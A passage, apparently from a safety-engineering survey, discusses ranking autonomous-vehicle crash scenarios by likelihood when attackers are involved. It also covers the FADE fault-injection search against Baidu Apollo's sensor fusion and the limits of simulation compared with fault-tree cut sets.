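Ranking crashes by likelihood is again a problem when an attacker is involved, because the ranking depends on a guess about how often people attack. Suppose one crash needs an attack together with a fault of probability 0.1, while another needs only faults and has probability 0.001. The program will rank the first crash higher only if the engineers assume that the attack has a probability above 0.01. They can avoid this guess by choosing the attack in advance and searching only for the most likely faults to go with it.

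Other searches leave out attackers. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, which uses a genetic algorithm to look for camera and LiDAR faults that make Baidu Apollo drive unsafely. FADE found such faults, and experiments with real vehicles supported the results. It counts safety violations without assessing their severity, so a light bump and a fatal crash would count the same.

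Simulation needs a realistic model of the car, its sensors and the traffic, which takes far more work to build than a tree. The result is also less complete than a list of cut sets. Each crash the search finds is only one path and does not give the total probability of crashing, and the search may stop before it finds a crash that is possible. Before engineers can add a crash to the tree as a new cut set, they have to rerun the simulation without each disturbance in turn to see which ones the crash needed.
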